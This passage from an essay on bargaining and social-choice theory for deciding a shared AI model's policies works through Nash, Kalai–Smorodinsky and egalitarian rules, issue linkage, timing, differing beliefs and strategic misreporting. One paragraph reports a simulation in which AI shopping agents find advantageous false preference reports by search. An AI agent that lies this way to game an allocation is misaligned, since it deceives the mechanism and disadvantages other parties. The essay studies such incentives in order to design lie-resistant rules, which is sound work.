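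| Nash | (9, 9) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (9, 9) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Egalitarian | (9, 9) | (−8.55, 0.45) | (0.45, −8.55) | (−8.1, −8.1) |
| Largest sum | (9, 9) | (9.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 9.5) | (9, 9) |

Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, each separate bargain amounts to a coin toss. If B then let the model write every speech, A would gain 9.5 and B would lose 0.5. If A gave up the violent scenes in return, B would gain 9.5 and A would lose 0.5. This trade would leave each group 9 units better off, but separate bargains don't allow it. The egalitarian rule does even worse. On each topic, it limits the group with more at stake to the same small gain as the other group, so each group gets its way on the topic it cares more about only one time in twenty.

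Adding up utilities avoids the problem if the value of the speeches doesn't depend on what the model does about violence, because the total over both topics is then the sum of the totals for each. The result is the same for any exchange rate at which one unit for A is worth between 1/19 and 19 units for B. But each group needs a single scale for both topics. If the arbitrator rescaled utilities to run from 0 to 1 on each topic separately, both topics would end in a tie. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude against the Nash rule, partly because of its inconsistency, but the rescaled sum they prefer has the same weakness when applied topic by topic.

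A real veto makes separate bargains even worse. Suppose the present model writes violent scenes but no speeches, so the fallback is (−9, −9). B vetoes any change on speeches because it would lose 1 unit, and A vetoes any change on violence for the same reason. Both groups then keep a model they consider terrible, although a joint bargain would give them (9, 9).

Research on negotiation supports linking issues. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation* finds that when two self-interested parties are unsure of each other's deadlines, each does best if they settle all the issues as a package, rather than separately at the same time or in sequence. *Negotiation across multiple issues* (2016) proves that linking issues can also make more cooperation possible when coalitions could break away, as when several firms consider one joint venture for all their projects instead of one for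 each.

### Agreement in stages

Groups can also bargain in stages, reaching a limited agreement first and using it as the fallback for a larger bargain. Kalai made indifference to such staging an axiom. Suppose a small feasible set S lies inside a larger set T, and both have the fallback d. If f is the bargaining rule, the axiom requires

f(T, d) = f(T, f(S, d))

Settling the small problem first must not change the final result. The egalitarian rule and the other proportional rules satisfy this condition because they move from the fallback along a line with a fixed direction, so an early agreement is a point further along the same line.

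The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can change direction when more options become available. In the running example, suppose the developer can at first build only X and a weak version of Z that is worth 0 to A and 2 to B. Later, it can build X, Y and the full version of Z.

| Rule | Single bargain over the full menu | First-stage agreement | Final agreement after two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 4) | (5, 1) | (7, 3) |
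| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.25, 3.75) | (5, 1) | (7.18, 2.82) |
| Egalitarian | (4.5, 4.5) | (1.67, 1.67) | (4.5, 4.5) |

B had little to gain at the first stage, and the poor terms it accepted there weaken its position later. Under the first two rules, whoever schedules the stages can therefore influence the outcome, and B would be wise to delay. *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2012) finds that delay can occur for a related reason. In its model, the parties can settle one issue now and another only later, and each cares more about a different one. They may leave the first issue open until they can also negotiate the second. If they can make partial agreements, they always settle at least part of the first issue while they wait, but may leave the rest open.

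Interim agreements are easiest to reach under proportional rules. Rachmilevitch considers parties who know their fallback but not whether some extra options will become available. They would like an interim contract in case the talks collapse before then, but may refuse to sign one that could weaken their position later. Rachmilevitch proves that, under mild conditions, only the proportional rules always allow a contract that improves everyone's fallback without changing the final outcome, whichever options turn out to be available.

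Kalai's axiom doesn't prevent the egalitarian rule from producing (−8.1, −8.1) when issues are settled separately, because the axiom assumes that the second bargain covers the whole menu and can replace the first agreement. A developer that settles speeches and then violence treats each decision as final. The developer can fix this by adding a joint round at the end, with the separate settlements as its fallback. All three rules then select (9, 9), whether the fallback is (0, 0) or (−8.1, −8.1). Whatever the numbers, such a round can't leave any group worse off than the separate settlements did.

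### Bargaining before the facts are known

Waiting for information can have the same effect as separating issues. Suppose only one of the two requests, speeches or violent scenes, will come up, and each is equally likely. If the groups agree on a plan in advance, each expects 4.5 units, half of what it gets from the joint bargain. If they wait to see which request comes up, they toss a coin under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, and each expects 0.

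The groups may also disagree about when to bargain. In the running example, suppose there is an even chance that the developer will be able to build Y. The groups can agree now on what to do in each case, or wait to find out and then bargain over the available options.

| Rule | Expected utilities from planning now | Expected utilities from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (5.67, 3.40) | (5.50, 3.50) |
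| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (5.67, 3.40) | (5.63, 3.38) |
| Egalitarian | (4.25, 4.25) | (4.13, 4.13) |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules lead to the same plan: use Y if the developer can build it, and otherwise use X in 53 per cent of cases and Z in the rest. Under the Nash rule, B would do slightly better if the groups waited to bargain until they knew whether Y was possible, because they would then use X in only half of cases if it was not. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, both groups would do worse by waiting.

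Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, showed that few rules avoid such conflicts. If a rule is efficient and its outcome for an average of bargaining problems is the average of its outcomes for each problem, so that timing makes no difference, it must be utilitarian. If timing can matter but early agreement must hurt nobody, only utilitarian and egalitarian rules also satisfy efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

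*Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian* (2018) defends a scale-invariant alternative that rescales each party's utility to run from 0 to 1 and maximizes the sum. According to the paper, this rule is efficient when the parties face a lottery over future bargains, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. This advantage can disappear if the arbitrator rescales utilities separately for each request, because the choices about speeches and violence then end in ties, as before.

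### Groups with different beliefs

The timing examples assume that the groups agree on the probabilities. If they disagree, they can also trade on their predictions. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's sensors will register the cake as red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that they will register green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake on a red reading and Bob the whole cake on a green one, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 each would get from half the cake.

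Critch proves that every efficient policy for parties with different beliefs follows this pattern. At each step, the machine maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

where the w's are fixed starting weights, P₁ is the probability that the first party's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, and E₁ is the utility that party now expects, by its own beliefs. The second party's terms work in the same way. With equal starting weights, a red reading makes Alice's weight nine times Bob's, so she gets the whole cake. A robot that kept its weights fixed would leave at least one of them expecting less than 27. If the parties share the same beliefs, P₁ always equals P₂ and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

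Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), tested such a machine in a simulated grid that represents a frozen lake. One party wanted the machine to reach the first goal and believed that its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that each move had a 20 per cent chance of slipping. When no moves slipped, the machine headed for the second goal at first but turned towards the first after eight successful moves, a run that had only about a 17 per cent chance under the second party's beliefs. In a world where moves could slip, the first move slipped. The first party had considered that impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

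Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party expected at each step. In the world without slips, those expectations fell sharply once the machine changed course, and in the slippery world the losing party could tell after one move that its goal was out of reach. They warn that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The groups that share an AI model may not still endorse such a deal later. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that complaints about the model will fall next year, and B is 90 per cent sure that they will rise. They agree to adopt X permanently if complaints fall and Z if they rise. A expects 9 and B expects 5.4, so both prefer this to Y. A year later, one of them has its favourite policy and the other has nothing. The loser has no reason to keep supporting the result except its promise, as after a permanent coin toss. If the true chance that complaints would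 fall was between a third and 60 per cent, Y would have been better for both groups from the start.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between respecting unanimous preferences before uncertainty resolves and after. They also stress that Harsanyi's results extend poorly when people have their own subjective probabilities. For a model that needs lasting support, the groups' preferences afterwards seem to matter more. Critch's theorem covers only their preferences beforehand, and he acknowledges that it ignores their fallbacks. It also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't want to change its own, so the groups should at least share their evidence before they bet.

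They could also let the bet decide only half of conversations and use Y in the rest. The outcome would then be (8, 2) or (3, 5). Before the bet was settled, A would expect 7.5 and B 4.7, which is still better than Y for both, and the loser would keep half of what Y would have given it.

### How much to put into one bargain

A joint bargain over everything is impossible in practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions about a model's behaviour produce more than a million complete policies, and no group can say how much it values each one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same point about individual decisions, and add that any way of dividing the choices into smaller bargains seems arbitrary.

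At the other extreme, Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI system could simulate a bargain in each situation it meets. Their sample instructions ask a language model to list everyone involved, think of possible actions (including some the description leaves out), and work out what those people would agree to if they negotiated rationally for mutual benefit. This method doesn't require a complete list of preferences. But if the simulated parties consider each request separately, they can't trade a concession on speeches for one on violence.

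When topics don't affect one another, groups can get most of the benefit of a joint bargain with much less information. Each group only has to report how much each topic matters to it relative to the others, which takes 20 numbers for 20 topics. A would report that speeches matter 19 times as much as violent scenes, and B would report the reverse. But some topics interact. A group might accept a model that writes campaign speeches and one that remembers users' personal details, but object to a model that does both, because it could tailor propaganda to each user. Asking about every pair of 20 topics would add 190 questions, so the developer should ask only about pairs where an interaction seems likely.

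The most practical approach is probably to settle routine topics separately and then hold a joint round on the few that matter most. Choosing the topics for that round gives the developer some of the same power as controlling the menu. B would have little to ask for in return for its concessions if every topic mattered mainly to A, so each group should be able to add some topics of its own.

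## Can a group gain by misreporting its preferences?

So far the rules have used the groups' true utilities. In practice the groups report these numbers themselves, and a group can sometimes gain by misreporting them. Because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are scale invariant, B can't change their outcomes by multiplying all its utilities by ten. But it may be able to change them by misreporting how its gains compare with one another.

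Suppose B reports that Y is worth 2.5 to it instead of 4, and reports its other utilities truthfully. B now seems to care mostly about Z, so the Nash rule chooses Y in six cases out of seven and Z in the seventh. B's true utility rises from 4 to about 4.29, and A's falls from 6 to about 5.14.

B can overdo this. If B reports a value below 2.4 for Y, mixtures of X and Z appear better for both groups than Y, and the rule stops using Y. If B reports 2, the rule picks an even mixture of X and Z, which gives B only 3.

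Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B can raise its true utility from 3.75 to about 4.18 by reporting its utility for Y as 3. Under the egalitarian rule, B can raise its true utility from 4.5 to about 5.14 just by halving all its numbers, which makes it look hard to please. If the arbitrator added up utilities, B would exaggerate instead. Multiplying its numbers by four gives Z a total of 24, against 22 for Y and 10 for X.

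If X and Z were the only options, B could not gain by changing the numbers it reports, because the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would choose an even mixture anyway. The compromise, Y, creates the opportunity to lie because its share of the mixture depends on how much each group says it likes Y relative to its favourite.

### When both groups lie

A can do the same by reporting Y as 4 instead of 6. The table gives the groups' true utilities under the Nash rule.

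| | B is honest | B reports Y as 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | (6, 4) | (5.14, 4.29) |
| A reports Y as 4 | (6.67, 3.33) | (5, 3) |

Each group gains by lying if the other is honest, but loses by lying if the other lies too. When both lie, Y looks worse than a coin toss between X and Z, so they lose a compromise that both wanted. Game theorists call this pattern "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The group that first convinces the other it won't change its report has the advantage.

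### Lies about the fallback and about numbers

B can't lie about what the fallback is, since everyone can see the present model. But the rules also depend on how much B values that model, which B can misreport. Suppose B claims to like the present model as much as an even chance of X or Z, which would make it worth 3.

| Rule | B's utility if honest | After the lies described above | After claiming the present model is worth 3 |
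|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4 | 4.29 | 4.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3.75 | 4.18 | 4.69 |
| Egalitarian | 4.5 | 5.14 | 5.25 |

B can gain even more by exaggerating further. If B says the present model is worth 5 to it, the Nash rule gives B 5.5 and A 1.5, and A still has no reason to refuse. Unlike a threat, the claim doesn't change what would happen without an agreement, so B doesn't have to prepare anything harmful. But A may do the same. If both groups claim that the present model is worth 5 to them, no mixture gives both that much, and they keep a model that is really worth 0 to each.

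B can also exaggerate how much it dislikes A's favourite. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, if B claims that X is worth −2, A's ideal falls and B's utility rises from 3.75 to 4.05.

If a rule weights groups by membership, a group can also gain by overstating its membership. Suppose A and B are the same size. Under the weighted Nash rule, A gains nothing by claiming 60 per cent of the members, because the outcome is still Y, but claiming 75 per cent raises its utility from 6 to 7.5. Under the unweighted rule, A can get the same 7.5 by registering as three organisations.

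Splitting has no effect under the egalitarian rule if each new organisation reports the same utilities as the old one. But if an organisation's utility is the sum of its members' utilities, each half of A would honestly report utilities half as large as A's. The rule would then give each half the same utility as B, and A's total would rise from 4.5 to 6.67. Merging can also benefit organisations, as it does for like-minded ones under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with membership weights.

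### Dividing a good and sharing one

The best-known results on misreporting concern dividing goods. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, considered two people who use the Nash rule to divide one good, such as money. Both are risk-averse, and neither may claim to enjoy risk. The rule gives more to the less risk-averse person, so each does best to report valuing every dollar equally, whatever the other reports. Both then make the same report, and the rule splits the good equally.

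In the earlier example, honest reports gave $66.67 to the person who valued every dollar equally and $33.33 to the one with the square-root utility. The second person can get $50 by claiming to value every dollar equally too. This lie removes the advantage the first person gained from being less averse to risk, which made the honest outcome hard to defend.

*Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) shows how much this result depends on the ban on risk-loving reports. Gómez lifts the ban and lets a coin toss decide who gets the whole good if the reports produce a feasible set that isn't convex. Any division that both people like at least as much as the coin toss can then be an equilibrium. The person with the square-root utility could get anything from $25 to $50, and whoever commits to a report first has the advantage.

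When there are several goods to divide, people can also lie about which ones they like. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that lying can still lead to a reasonable division under a class of rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. When each person chooses which preferences to report, the equilibria include any division that could result if both had equal budgets and bought what they truly wanted at prices that matched demand to supply, though there are other equilibria too.

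These results don't apply to a shared AI model. B can't take half of Y and leave the rest for A, so equal division has no counterpart. Model policies also don't come in quantities, so "valuing every unit equally" has no meaning.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) studies a closer case, in which people pay for a public good with a private good such as money. The equilibria in which people report that they value every unit equally match Lindahl outcomes, where each person pays a personal price for the public good and everybody wants the same amount at these prices. With any number of people, this match requires that everyone prefer having some of both goods to having none of one of them.

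Without that assumption, the match can fail even for two people. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, both claim to care so little about the public good that the rule doesn't provide it. Neither can gain by changing their report alone, although they could both do better by changing their reports together. This failure resembles what happens when A and B both overstate the value of the present model. The favourable half of the result depends on payments, so it offers little reassurance about groups that won't accept money for giving way on abortion.

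### Rules that leave no reason to lie

Results from voting theory apply directly because everyone in an election gets the same winner. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) studies methods that turn people's rankings into a probability for each option. Such a method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others report.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof method is a lottery over two kinds of rule: those where one person's ballot decides everything, and those where only two options fixed in advance can win. For example, the organisers could draw one ballot from a hat and choose its favourite, or draw two options and hold a majority vote between them. If there are at least three options and the method must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, the only method left is random dictatorship, which gives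 each person a fixed chance of choosing alone. If the lottery itself must also be efficient, one person must be a permanent dictator.

Letting voters report utilities, and not only rankings as Gibbard's voters do, doesn't help. Random dictatorship is still the only strategy-proof method that meets a weak unanimity condition, which applies when everyone has the same favourite. Aanund Hylland proved this in 1980, and *Strategy-Proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, by Dutta, Peters and Sen, gives a new proof. The result allows ties like A's between Z and the present model, or B's between X and the present model, as long as each group has a single favourite. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), only weaker versions of random dictatorship remain if ties for first place are allowed too.

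If A and B have an equal chance of dictating, the outcome is a coin toss between X and Z, which gives them (5, 3) on average. Each group gets one unit less than under Y. If A has 60 per cent of the members and a 60 per cent chance of dictating, the average is (6, 2.4), and only B does worse than under Y.

Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, show that every strategy-proof method is scale-invariant (it ignores the zero and unit of each person's utilities), except perhaps in a negligible set of cases. If the outcome must also vary uniformly continuously with the reports, the method can use only rankings. Uniform continuity is a very demanding condition, though. When all of someone's utilities are close to zero, a tiny change in them can completely change their ratios, so a scale-invariant method that responds to ratios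 will violate the condition.

A developer can improve on random dictatorship if it already knows that the groups rank the policies in opposite orders. It randomly picks one group and a number p between 0 and 1. That group chooses between Y for certain and a lottery that gives its own favourite with probability p and the other group's favourite otherwise. A false answer can only get the group something it likes less. With honest answers, the expected utilities are about (5.68, 3.61), so the groups lose roughly a third as much as they would from the coin toss. Hylland's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers methods that must work for every set of preferences.

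Using this test only occasionally would not keep B honest in a Nash bargain. Suppose B reports a single value for Y, and the developer uses it in both the test and the bargain. If B knows what A has reported, B gains by understating Y unless the test decides about three quarters of cases or more.

### Raters and shopping agents

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it behaves like a Borda count. When A has 60 per cent of the raters, B's raters can make Y beat X by pretending to prefer Y to Z, as in the earlier Borda example, and B gets 4 instead of nothing. A's raters can respond by ranking Y last, which makes X win again.

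*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that limits what such lies can achieve. For each answer, the method finds the share of comparisons that the answer wins against its strongest rival. The share of people who like that answer best can't be larger than this. The method then uses each answer in proportion to this upper limit. With 60 per cent of raters in A, the limits are 60 per cent for X and 40 per cent each for Y and Z, so the model uses X 43 per cent of the time and Y and Z 29 per cent each. This gives the groups (6, 2.86), slightly better for B than random dictatorship with the same shares.

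Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that a group with a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above

(w + 1)/2

by lying. For B, with 40 per cent, the limit is 70 per cent, and a tighter version of the bound gives 40 per cent in this example. Neither ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback nor Nash learning, the method based on Nash's equilibrium, has any limit of this kind.

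The guarantee concerns the probability that a group's favourite is chosen, which can differ from what the group cares about. If B's raters falsely rank Y last, Z's share rises from 29 to 40 per cent, but Y's share drops to zero and B's utility falls from 2.86 to 2.4.

In a simulation based on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, one group's misreporting raised the probability that its favourite film was chosen by an average of 0.061 under reinforcement learning from human feedback, 0.012 under Nash learning and 0.0009 under one setting of the new method. This protection came with less popular choices. At the new method's most proportional setting, people preferred its choice to a random film about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

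Aldridge's *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) found both kinds of lie in a program that assigns scarce products to AI shopping agents. Each agent reports how much its user cares about features such as price and battery life. In a version that used the raw numbers, an agent could change who got what by doubling every number in its report. In one example, this reduced the Nash product to zero. Dividing each report by its overall size fixed the problem.

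An agent could still gain by lying about the relative importance of features. Aldridge simulated ten agents competing for ten pairs of headphones. With honest reports, one agent ended up about 9.6 units worse off than under a random assignment. A random search through 200,000 possible reports found a lie that left it 24.1 units better off than under a random assignment. The assignment method isn't one of the three bargaining rules, and no human rater chose to lie in either simulation. But software can easily run a search like this, so a developer that lets AI agents report on people's behalf should expect them to find advantageous lies.

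### Making lies harder

The simplest defence is to use choices people made before they knew a bargain would depend on them, since they had no reason to distort those choices to influence it. But old data provides little information about policies nobody had tried. The defence also works properly only once, because after the first bargain people know that their choices may count in the next one.

A developer could instead infer preferences from what people do. Members of B who want to hide their liking for balanced answers would then have to stop asking for them. But an organised group might put up with that for a few weeks.

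Having a language model estimate each group's utilities stops groups from reporting false ones directly, but it adds other errors. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models score travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They rewrote each plan in 55 ways that left its content the same. For the better plans with eight people, scores varied 2.6 times as much across the rewrites as across repeated scorings of identical text. As groups got larger, this variation grew fastest for rewrites that changed how the text discussed the people, such as their order or where the evidence about them appeared. A group that can't lie about its utilities might therefore still gain by influencing the wording. Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating each person's satisfaction separately and fixing everybody's weight before scoring starts.

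Audits work well for facts. A developer can check membership lists, look for organisations with the same members, and ask a group that claims to have its own model to demonstrate it. It can't check in the same way whether Y is worth 4 or 2.5 to B, but it may be able to catch large lies about the fallback. If B's members have complained for a year that the present model won't discuss politics, a claim that they value that model almost as much as Z isn't believable. I would audit claims about the fallback first, because lying about it can gain a group the most.

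Keeping reports secret until everyone has submitted one makes lying riskier. When B reports Y as 2.5 under the Nash rule, it gains 0.29 if Y is worth 6 to A. If Y is worth only 5 to A, the lie eliminates the compromise and B loses 1 unit. B would have to be at least 78 per cent sure that Y is worth 6 to A to expect to gain from this lie.

Börgers and Postl's *Efficient Compromising* (2009) shows how much a well-designed rule can achieve with this kind of uncertainty. In their model, two people rank three options in opposite orders, as A and B rank X, Y and Z. Each person's favourite is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0, and only that person knows how much they value the middle option, the compromise. With equal weights, the compromise gives the highest total utility whenever its values to the two people add up to more than 1. On this scale Y is worth 0.6 to A and 0.67 to B, so Y gives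 them the highest total utility.

No rule can always make that choice and also make honesty each person's best policy on average. But a rule can come very close by giving people who report a higher value for the compromise a greater chance of getting it and a smaller chance of getting their favourite. Börgers and Postl computed the best such rule for 80 equally likely values per person. It differed from the ideal mainly by rejecting the compromise when either person valued it below about 0.08, and it lost 0.015 per cent of total welfare. Across 100 different distributions of values, the loss stayed below 0.025 per cent. If each person could insist on a coin toss between the two favourites, the loss with equally likely values would be 2.23 per cent.

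These figures are much more encouraging than Gibbard's theorem, because honesty only has to be best on average, given what each person believes about the other. But the rule maximises a sum, and it assumes that everyone agrees on how likely the different values are and that one person's value reveals nothing about the other's. Groups that have argued in public for years probably know more about each other than these assumptions allow.

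Groups may misreport their preferences even under a rule that rewards honesty. In the experiment in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, people kept shading their bids when honesty was strictly the best strategy. A developer that adopts such a rule would also have to convince the groups that honesty is in their interest, perhaps by letting them try false reports in practice rounds.
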